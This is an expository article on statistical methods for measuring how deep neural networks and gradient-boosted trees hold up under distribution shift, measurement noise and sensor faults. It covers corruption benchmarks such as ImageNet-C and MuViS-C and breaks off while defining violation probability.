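# Statistical methods for assessing how robust deep networks and gradient-boosted trees are to distribution shift and noisy inputs

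## What do distribution shift, noisy inputs and robustness mean?

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new ones. The rule may predict a patient's risk of death from blood tests, or identify an object from the pixels of a photograph. Developers usually test the model on examples held back from the same dataset. In use, the model receives data from another hospital, year or camera, and some of those data contain errors. Robustness assessment covers the statistical methods for measuring how much of its performance the model keeps on such data, estimating that performance before anyone can measure it, and bounding how bad it could get. The two families of model that matter most here are deep neural networks, which dominate work on images, sound and text, and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and are a standard choice for tabular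 data.

### A risk model in a new hospital

Suppose a hospital builds a model that predicts the probability of some outcome from a few measurements, including blood glucose. A second hospital adopts the model, but its glucose monitor comes from another manufacturer and reads a little high. The model then predicts higher risks, even though the patients are no sicker.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated this kind of error with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They raised the model's only input by a constant equal to a quarter of the standard deviation of its exact value. The model still ranked patients equally well. Its c-statistic, the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, stayed at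 0.700. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), rose only from 0.218 to 0.219. However, their coefficient for the average level of risk implies that the predicted odds were about 17% too high, so a patient with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of roughly 54%. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk would treat too many people, and neither of these two usual scores would show much sign of the problem.

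A laboratory result depends on the instrument, its calibration and the batch of reagent, so a model may lose performance on another platform even when the test has the same name and unit (Li and Plebani, 2026, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*). It is hard to guess which changes will do harm, though. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a neural network that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, the monitoring system found no shift. It did find shifts at another hospital, where the instruments were working properly but the number of tests for BNP (heart strain) and D-dimer (clotting) had changed. The model's c-statistic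 then fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease.

### Expected loss and the test set

Write $X$ for the inputs, $Y$ for the label (the true answer), $f$ for the model and $L$ for a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. If cases come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(Y, f(X))].$$

Nobody can compute this number, since that would take every possible patient. As Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain, practitioners put an average over $n$ available cases in its place:

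$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

The average loss on the training cases is too low, sometimes by a large margin, because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore compute the average on a test set, a sample not used in training. If the $n$ test cases are independent draws from $P$, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus the average loss.

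All this concerns $P$, the first hospital's distribution. The second hospital draws its patients from some other distribution $Q$ and needs $R_Q(f)$. Using $R_P(f)$ in its place assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are the same, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats as part of the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed data). Distribution shift means that the two joint distributions of inputs and labels differ. A bigger test set from the first hospital doesn't help, because it only estimates $R_P(f)$ more precisely. Even a separately collected dataset can have the same problem. Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be missing from every dataset.

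Two samples from the same population also differ by chance, but *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses "shift" only for systematic differences that sampling variability did not cause. Yu and colleagues observe that no model can generalize to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so any claim about robustness needs to specify the shifts it covers.

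Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from another distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The shift gap is a model's ID performance minus its OOD performance, both measured on cases it did not train on. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, subtract ID from OOD performance instead, so drops in performance appear as negative numbers.

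### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. Dockès and colleagues describe a model that estimates tumour volume from CT scans, trained on a research archive that excluded grainy images. The clinic has grainy images too, but the distribution of tumour volumes for a given image is the same. A model that captured the relation across all inputs remains the best available predictor. In their illustration, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve predicts poorly on the new inputs, while a more flexible polynomial still predicts well. Even an ideal model can have a higher loss after covariate shift, because more of the new cases are ambiguous.

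Label shift changes the label frequencies $P(Y)$ but not $P(X|Y)$. For example, a disease may become rarer but still look the same in those who have it. Suppose half the patients in the training data were ill, and the model gives someone an 80% risk, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only one person in ten is ill where the model is used, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so this person's odds become 4 to 9 and the risk is 31%. This correction uses Bayes' rule and requires the new frequency of the disease, but no retraining.

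Concept shift is a change in $P(Y|X)$. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an example from COVID-19. People with mild illness stayed away from hospitals, admissions moved sharply towards high-risk patients, and the relation that hospital occupancy models had learned no longer held.

The glucose monitor example is covariate and concept shift at once, though nothing happened to the patients. Recorded values are higher, so $P(X)$ has changed. A recorded 7.5 now belongs to a patient whose true value is, say, 7.0, so the risk that goes with any recorded value has changed as well. Gardner and colleagues note that almost all real shifts mix all three types in unknown proportions.

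### Noise in inputs, noise in labels, and adversaries

Luijken and colleagues describe input error with a model from the measurement literature. The recorded value is

$$W = \psi + \theta X + \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is the more exact measurement, $\psi$ a constant offset, $\theta$ a stretching factor and $\varepsilon$ random scatter around zero. Random error has only the scatter, like repeated readings from one bathroom scale. Systematic error has an offset or a stretch: heavier people tend to understate their weight, which makes $\theta$ less than 1. Differential error depends on the outcome, as when people who fell ill recall their medical history in more detail than people who did not.

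Random error in the inputs removes information, and the simulations show that a change in the amount of error does separate harm. When measurements were equally noisy in both settings, the predicted risks remained well calibrated, meaning that they agreed with observed frequencies. When measurements were noisier at the new site, the c-statistic fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the risks became far too extreme. Cleaner measurements at the new site raised the c-statistic from 0.655 to 0.745, but the risks were then much too close to the average. Better equipment can therefore worsen a model's calibration while improving its ranking. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) reports later simulations of models for the time until an event, in which some combinations of error left a model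 less accurate than giving every patient the average risk.

Label noise is a different problem from input noise. A wrong diagnosis in the training data distorts the rule that the model learns, and one in the test data distorts the model's measured accuracy. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%.

Random noise also differs from perturbations chosen to fool the model. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) draws this distinction between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. Chosen perturbations can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. For example, suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, and each input moves up or down by one unit. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score shifts by about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If an adversary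 moves every input in the same direction, the score shifts by 10,000 units. Good results under random noise are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks.

### How the two families compute a prediction

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and sets every negative result to zero:

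$$g^{(0)} = x, \qquad g^{(k)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\right).$$

The zeroing step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. The last layer omits it and outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. For any one input, some units output zero and the others pass their value through. As long as that pattern holds, the layers combine into a single linear function plus a constant, so the scores are piecewise linear and have no jumps. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens to the scores as the input moves outward along a ray. The ray eventually stays in one linear region, where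 the scores change at a constant rate. Under a very mild condition on the weights, the probability of one class then tends to 1 for almost every direction. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to pixel values, which are bounded. Networks with smooth units are only approximately piecewise linear.

A decision tree asks a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether glucose exceeds 7, and ends in a leaf that holds a number. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, $F(x) = \sum_m f_m(x)$, fitting each one to the errors left by the sum of the trees before it. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic function turns the total into a probability. Since every leaf holds a constant, the sum is piecewise constant and jumps only where an input crosses a threshold. Beyond a feature's outermost threshold, the prediction no longer changes with that feature. *Drive Failure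 and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk failures, gives the example of calendar year as an input, where all future years fall in the same leaf as the last training years.

This flatness can cause large errors. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, fitted boosted trees to the histories of individual customers or products and then used the model to predict their total. A single tree cannot predict more than the largest target in its training data. A sum of trees can exceed that target, but the highest output in 48 fitted models was 0.95 times the target. If the true total is $g$ times the largest training target, a forecast no higher than that target falls short by at least $1 - 1/g$ of the total, or 87.5% when $g$ is 8. On M5, a public retail sales dataset, the forecast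 was 496 times too low. Scaling each series before training prevented the collapse. A LightGBM option that puts linear functions in the leaves instead of constants only reduced it.

If a monitor at the second hospital added 0.5 to every reading, most patients' tree predictions would stay the same, but a few would jump because the reading crossed a threshold. The network's scores would shift slightly for nearly every patient. Which of these does more harm depends on the data, so model structure alone doesn't determine which family is more robust.

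### Several meanings of "robust"

In one usage, a robust model gives the same output when something irrelevant changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies this definition to records from several sources. It treats the source $Z$ as a nuisance and requires $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for any two sources $z$ and $z'$. If this holds, the expected loss stays constant when the mix of labels within each source changes, as long as the overall label frequencies do not. Invariance alone does not make a model useful, since a model that gives every patient the same risk satisfies it. It is also the wrong goal when the change is real, because a patient whose glucose has truly risen ought to get a new prediction.

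More often, "robustness" refers to performance. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) defines it, for both distribution shift and noisy inputs, as a network's ability to maintain its performance. A small shift gap would meet that definition. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) requires both small error on the laboratory distribution and little added error outside it. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of road users, shows why both are needed. A weak predictor can degrade little because its performance was already poor, so the benchmark reports two scores. "Quality" compares a model under shift with a naive predictor that has no map and no information about other road users, and "stability" compares it with a counterpart trained without controlled shift.

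Engineers may also care about the violation probability, which is the chance that a randomly perturbed input makes the model break a stated requirement. It depends on both the requirement and the model.

The same models can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these meanings is used. In a hypothetical example, two classifiers each classify 1,000 patients twice, once from clean records and once from records with random measurement error.

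| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean records | 900 | 780 |
| Correct on noisy records | 840 | 770 |
| Right answers that turned wrong | 70 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that turned right | 10 | 5 |

Model B looks more robust if the word means unchanged output (20 changed answers against 80 for model A) or a small loss of accuracy (1 percentage point against 6). Model A is more accurate under noise, at 84% against 77%. Which model has the lower violation probability depends on the requirement. A does if the answer on the noisy record must be correct (it fails in 16% of cases, against 23% for B), but B does if noise must not overturn a correct answer (it fails in 15 of 780 cases, against 70 of 900 for A). A hospital that has to use the noisy records and cares only about correct answers should still pick A.

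## How are models tested on deliberately corrupted inputs?

The comparison of models A and B needed a clean and a noisy version of every patient record. Real data rarely come in such pairs, so testers usually make the noisy version themselves. They start with a labeled test set and choose several corruptions, such as noise or a stuck sensor, and several severity levels for each. They apply each corruption to the inputs at each severity, run the model without retraining it, and measure its performance each time. They then summarize what may be thousands of results in one or two numbers.

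These tests keep the original labels, which assumes that the corruption does not change the right answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after some blurring. The assumption can fail at high severities, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest level of a well-known image test because the object is often no longer visible. In tabular data, the assumption holds when a glucose value is raised to imitate a badly calibrated monitor, but not when it is raised to imitate a sicker patient. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025), which proposes a way to choose among clinical models, adds noise to the validation inputs but not the validation labels, because noisy labels can distort the comparison.

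### ImageNet-C and its two error measures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design many later tests copy. It applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Models should not train on these corruptions, because training on one kind helps little with others and the score would then overstate robustness. Four extra corruptions are provided for tuning and don't count towards the score.

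Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network, on the same images. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. This number rewards a model that was simply better to begin with. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

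$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

A network can have a better mCE than AlexNet but a worse relative mCE. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%. It also made fewer mistakes on corrupted images, with an mCE of 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, which means that corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from higher accuracy in general. Some designs did better, such as DenseNet-121, which had a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%) than ResNet-50 despite making slightly more errors on clean images (25.6%).

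They also tested robustness in the other sense, whether the output stays the same, using sequences of images that differ very slightly from one frame to the next. When the image scale changed gradually, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Batch normalization, which rescales values inside a network, made one network more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on these sequences.

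Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, dropped the AlexNet yardstick. With $P_{c,s}$ for performance under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, they defined mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC):

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

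Their detector, Faster R-CNN, had an average precision (a 0-to-100 score for finding and labelling objects) of 36.3 on clean everyday photographs and 36.4 on clean street scenes. Corruption lowered the score to 18.2 on the photographs and 12.2 on the street scenes, which contain many small objects, so rPC was 50% and 33%. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC but also ask for clean performance and rPC, because a higher mPC can come from better clean performance or from a smaller drop under corruption.

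### Which corruptions, and how strong?

A model's average score on a benchmark depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. Including several overlapping corruptions gives extra weight to one kind of robustness. ImageNet-C probably gives extra weight to noise robustness in this way, since its three kinds of noise seem to test nearly the same thing. In the results for seven networks, the corruption errors for the three never differ by more than six percentage points within a network.

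Severity also matters, because one model can be better than another at mild levels and worse at strong ones. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog or a painting style in gradual steps, and tested more than 40 classifiers. A standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than its competitors when the painting style was weak, and more when it was strong. They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest level at which the classifier gets it wrong. With snow, failures accumulated gradually, but with a cartoon style most came at about the same level. Neither pattern is visible in an average across levels, so Dünkel and colleagues recommend publishing accuracy at each level.

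Mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this among 13 models that answer questions about images, which they tested with 19 corruptions at five severities. Part of the gain came from unstable changes from wrong to right answers, such as the 10 wrong answers that noise turned right for one model. They had picked images on which corruption changes predictions, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary images.

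Corruption tests still find weaknesses in recent models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six large image models from OpenAI and Meta, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ordinary edits such as JPEG compression or contrast changes altered those numbers enough to lower accuracy in tasks that relied on them. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that having more parameters did not by itself make vision-language models more robust. A good score is harder to interpret than a poor one, because a current model may have seen similar corruptions in training.

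### Corrupting a table

The pixels in an image share one scale, but the columns of a table may hold values as different as ages, incomes and postcodes. Tables can also contain more kinds of error than images. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35 types of error and error indicator for tables, but robustness tests mostly use a few simple substitutes for real errors.

The commonest is Gaussian noise in proportion to each feature's spread. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write it as

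$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sigma \cdot \mathrm{std}(X_i) \cdot \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the severity. This works for roughly bell-shaped features and badly for skewed ones. PiML's *Robustness* page, part of the documentation for a Python toolbox, gives the example of a feature with the values 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Its standard deviation is about 19, almost entirely because of the three large values. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise has a standard deviation of 1.9, which hardly matters to a 40 but turns the 1 negative about three times in ten.

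Quantile noise avoids this by shifting a value's rank. In the same example, a 3 sits at quantile 0.7. The toolbox adds a random 0.12, rounds 0.82 to the nearest available quantile, 0.8, and looks up the value there, which is 40. The result always lies within the observed range, but a small shift in rank may change the value greatly. The choice of noise can also affect whether a test detects anything. In *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024), two XGBoost models looked about equally robust under Gaussian noise, but one got worse faster under quantile noise.

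For a categorical feature, PiML picks each record with probability $p$ and draws a new category according to the frequencies in the data. The draw can return the old category. If three categories have shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, this happens 34% of the time, so a nominal severity of $p = 0.3$ changes only about 20% of the records. Because the noise is random, the toolbox repeats the test ten times and plots the spread of the results.

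A whole feature may also go missing. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed features from 12 datasets at test time, either at random or in order of their correlation with the label. They filled the gaps with the training mean or the most common category. Losing the features most correlated with the label did the most harm. When 40% of the features were missing in two-class problems, XGBoost lost 21.8% of its accuracy on average, while a plain neural network lost 6.2%. Mikriukov and colleagues instead blank out single entries and fill in the median. In another test, they shuffle a feature's values between records, which keeps its distribution but breaks its connection with the label.

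Several of these methods produce records that could not exist.

| Corruption | Is each value possible? | Can values contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Not always (1.2 children, a negative dose) | Yes |
| Quantile noise | Yes, if it returns only observed values | Yes |
| Resampled categories | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled feature | Yes | Yes |
| Missing feature, filled with a mean | Not always (2.4 children) | Yes |
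| Missing feature, left blank | Yes | No new contradiction |

Contradictions arise because each feature changes independently of the others. *TabPert* (2021) gives the example of shuffled dates that put a person's death before their birth. In Adult, a census dataset, one column holds a diploma and another the matching number of years of education, so only 16 pairs are possible. Changing the diploma alone always creates an impossible record. Counting the different pairs may not reveal the problem. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) checked programs that generate artificial rows for this dataset. One produced exactly 16 different pairs, but 61% of its rows contained a wrong pair.

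Impossible records can belong in a test, since people do type impossible things into databases. A weight ten times too high is a good corruption for imitating bad data entry, but a poor one for imitating ordinary variation between patients, or if a validation check would reject the record before the model saw it. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices that a tester has to make: the type of error (a wrong unit, or a "j" typed for an "h"), its rate, and its mechanism, meaning whether errors occur at random or depend on the data. The paper's cleaning program found about 65% of the errors whichever mechanism produced them, but cleaning improved later predictions by only 0.7% when errors occurred completely at random, and by about 3% when they depended on the data. Independent noise on every cell may therefore be a poor guide to the harm from real errors.

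### MuViS-C: ten ways for a sensor to fail

Sensor faults are easier to imitate, because engineers have catalogued how sensors fail. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) used those catalogues to build MuViS-C, a benchmark that tests gradient-boosted trees and neural networks in the same way. A virtual sensor estimates something hard to measure from sensors that are easier to read. The nine datasets cover two kinds of particulate air pollution in Beijing, battery charge, heart rate from a wristband, a chemical concentration in a simulated plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways speed of racing cars in three recording sessions. *MuViS* (2026) had already compared models on these data without faults and found boosted trees highly competitive, although some networks did better in particular domains.

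Every channel is standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the table, $x_t$ is the reading at time step $t$ in a window of $T$ steps (numbered from 0), $u = t/(T-1)$ runs from 0 to 1 across the window, and $s$ is the severity. The last column gives the error under each failure divided by the error on clean data, as a geometric mean over models and datasets.

| Failure | Corrupted reading | Error ratio |
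|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | keeps 40% of any excess beyond ±3(1 − s) | 1.073 |
| Hard trimming | cut off at ±3(1 − s) | 1.134 |
| Outliers | with probability 0.3s, adds a random number between −3 and 3 | 1.189 |
| Time-varying scaling | $x_t(1 + 2su)$ | 1.289 |
| Non-linear drift | $x_t + 3su^2$ | 1.451 |
| Scaling | $x_t(1 + 2s)$ | 1.460 |
| Noise | adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3s | 1.547 |
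| Linear drift | $x_t + 3su$ | 1.552 |
| Bias | $x_t + 3s$ | 1.809 |
| Hard fault | stuck at 3s | 1.922 |

The effect of a given severity differs greatly between rows. At $s = 0.05$, a bias shifts the readings by 0.15 standard deviations, which is minor. A hard fault at that severity holds the channel at a constant 0.15, which already removes all of its information. Trimming at $s = 0.05$ changes only readings almost three standard deviations from the mean.

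Each test applies one type of failure to one channel, at one of 20 severities from 0.05 to 1. Heart rate has six channels, which gives 1,200 tests per model. Brandt and colleagues measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), averaged over 200 random resamples of the test set. They trained two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and CatBoost, and four neural networks: ModernTCN (which slides filters along the time axis), PatchTSMixer (which mixes short segments of the series), xLSTM-Mixer (which processes the series step by step) and TST (a transformer). They then retrained TST in three ways meant to make it more robust. ISensD hides random sensors during training, PGD adds perturbations chosen to increase the error, and F2F first trains the network to reconstruct corrupted channels.

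The benchmark has three summary measures. With $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ for the sets of failures, channels and severities,

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}||\mathcal{C}||\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{d,c,s}\mathrm{RMSE}_{d,c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Both measure error, so lower is better, unlike in object detection. An rPC of 1 means no loss of performance. The third measure, the baseline crossing severity $s_{\text{cross}}$, is the lowest severity at which any failure on any channel makes the model no better than always predicting the training mean. Higher is better, and a model that never crosses gets the best rank.

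The next table gives mean ranks over the nine datasets (1 is best) and geometric means (GM). For clean error and mPC, the GM is relative to the best model on each dataset, so a model that was best on all nine would score 1.0.

| Model | Clean error, GM | mPC, rank | mPC, GM | rPC, rank | rPC, GM | Crossing severity, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 2.3 | 1.202 | 3.4 | 1.281 | 5.6 |
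| CatBoost | 1.297 | 2.6 | 1.162 | 4.1 | 1.385 | 4.9 |
| ModernTCN | 1.027 | 5.6 | 1.403 | 8.1 | 2.112 | 5.9 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 7.2 | 1.705 | 3.8 | 1.395 | 6.2 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.222 | 3.0 | 1.209 | 4.7 | 1.529 | 3.5 |
| TST | 1.329 | 6.0 | 1.476 | 7.9 | 1.716 | 6.2 |
| TST with PGD | 1.764 | 5.6 | 1.430 | 2.7 | 1.253 | 4.4 |
| TST with ISensD | 1.687 | 7.7 | 1.618 | 6.2 | 1.482 | 4.4 |
| TST with F2F | 1.601 | 5.1 | 1.318 | 4.1 | 1.272 | 3.7 |

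The trees have the lowest average error under corruption. XGBoost has the better mean rank and CatBoost the better geometric mean, so neither is clearly better. The Friedman test, which checks whether mean ranks across datasets differ by more than expected by chance, gave p < 0.001 for both mPC and rPC. In the follow-up comparisons, two models' mean ranks had to differ by about four to count as significantly different. XGBoost's mPC was significantly better than PatchTSMixer's and TST with ISensD's, but its lead over ModernTCN was not significant.

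xLSTM-Mixer has the best mean rank on crossing severity, the severity at which a model does no better than a constant prediction. It ranks ahead of the trees, but the differences between models are not significant (p = 0.187). XGBoost crosses at the lowest severity on tyre temperature and at 0.10 on battery charge. A model can have a low average error and still depend completely on one sensor. Because of how hard faults work, a crossing at 0.05 may only mean that the model cannot do without that sensor, so "severity" is a bit misleading here.

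All three kinds of robust training lowered TST's rPC and raised its clean error. ISensD also raised its error under corruption, from 1.476 to 1.618. It does much better if an operator can detect the faulty channel and replace it with its mean, in which case its error was only 3.4% above its clean error and its rPC was the lowest on all nine datasets. The comparison with the ordinary models is not entirely even, because F2F trains on channels with added bias, added noise or zeros, and the settings for PGD came from a small set of similar faults, while the ordinary models were trained on none of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich prohibit training on the test corruptions for this reason.

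Brandt and colleagues state four limits of their study. Their ten failures cannot cover everything that goes wrong with sensors. Only one sensor fails at a time, whereas a power cut or a heatwave can affect several. They tried the three training methods only on TST. They also set the maximum perturbation at three standard deviations and do not know whether a different maximum would change the rankings. In addition, they trained each model with only one random seed, and three of the nine datasets come from one motorsport collection, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than nine separate trials would provide.

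### Absolute against relative loss

On heart rate, ModernTCN has an rPC of 2.187 and XGBoost one of 1.301. Corruption more than doubles ModernTCN's error and raises XGBoost's by 30%, so XGBoost looks far more robust. Their mPC values are 5.27 and 12.38 beats per minute. Dividing mPC by rPC recovers the clean errors:

$$\frac{5.27}{2.187} \approx 2.4, \qquad \frac{12.38}{1.301} \approx 9.5.$$

Corruption raises the error of both ModernTCN and XGBoost by about 2.9 beats per minute. ModernTCN degrades more in relative terms only because rPC divides by the error on clean inputs, which is lower for ModernTCN. Its error under corruption is still less than half of XGBoost's, and its error with a broken sensor is lower than XGBoost's with every sensor working.

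A ratio of errors penalizes accurate models. A classifier that falls from 99% to 98% accuracy keeps 99% of its accuracy, but its error doubles. The two tree models show the same effect on battery charge. CatBoost has an rPC of 3.669 and XGBoost 2.159, yet CatBoost has the lower error under corruption.

rPC is still useful, however. On tyre temperature, ModernTCN again has the lower clean error, at 2.36 against XGBoost's 3.74. Under corruption, its error rises to 11.39, which is worse than a constant prediction, while XGBoost's rises only to 4.44. The absolute error is the better basis for choosing a model when the mix of faults is known. rPC is more useful as a warning that the result could change a lot if faults are more frequent or more severe than in the test.

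Even on heart rate, where ModernTCN does well on average, it can do badly in particular cases. At a severity of 0.45, at least one failure on a single channel makes it no better than always predicting the mean heart rate, which gives an error of about 23 beats per minute. XGBoost reaches the same point at 0.50.

### What the average assumes about frequency

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expected accuracy,

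$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

in which each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the real world. The mCE instead gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, because nobody has a census of fog and blur. MuViS-C likewise gives equal weight to every failure, channel and severity. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) makes uniform sampling of severities an explicit part of its protocol. Taken literally, this means that a sensor is as likely to be off by three standard deviations as by a twentieth of that, and as likely to stick as to drift. Real sensors presumably have many small faults and few large ones.

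The weights can change which model ranks higher. Measured relative to the best model on each dataset, ModernTCN has a lower average error than XGBoost when a sensor saturates (1.08 against 1.25 for hard trimming) or produces outliers (1.06 against 1.23). XGBoost has the lower error when a sensor sticks (1.22 against 1.71) or has a constant bias (1.27 against 1.74). Plant operators whose sensors fail mostly by saturating should probably not choose a model by the overall mPC.

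*Quantifying Robustness* (2025) multiplies the scores for different disturbances, so that a complete failure on one lowers the overall score. In a plain product, ten scores of 0.9 give about 0.35, the same as nine perfect scores and one of 0.35. Taking the minimum would distinguish these two cases, but it depends only on the score for the worst disturbance.

mPC also leaves out the time when nothing is broken. Take tyre temperature again, and suppose that one sensor is faulty a fraction $q$ of the time, with the same mix of faults as in the benchmark. If the cost is the average RMSE, ModernTCN costs $2.36 + 9.03q$ and XGBoost $3.74 + 0.70q$. ModernTCN is then the better choice as long as $q$ stays below about 17%, despite its terrible score under corruption. If large errors are especially costly, the threshold is lower. And if the requirement is that the error must almost never exceed some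 limit, no average will do, because the relevant quantity is then the violation probability. The MuViS-C software keeps the result for every combination of failure, channel and severity, so an operator with good maintenance records can replace the equal weights with real ones.

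## How is the probability of failure under random noise estimated?

A plant operator who cannot accept one wildly wrong reading in every thousand needs to know a virtual sensor's violation probability as well as its average error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave this quantity a general form. They express the requirement as a property function $s(x)$, which is negative while the model meets the requirement and zero or positive when the model breaks it. For a classifier that gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, with $c$ as the correct class, they use

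$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x).$$

A value of −3 means that the correct class leads by three points. For a virtual sensor whose error must stay below $t$, one could use $s(x) = |f(x) - y| - t$. The tester also has to choose a distribution $p(x)$ over noisy inputs, such as one patient's record plus Gaussian measurement error. The violation probability is then

$$\mathcal{I} = P_{X \sim p}\,(s(X) \ge 0) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\, p(x)\, dx,$$

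where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for inputs that break the requirement and 0 for all others.

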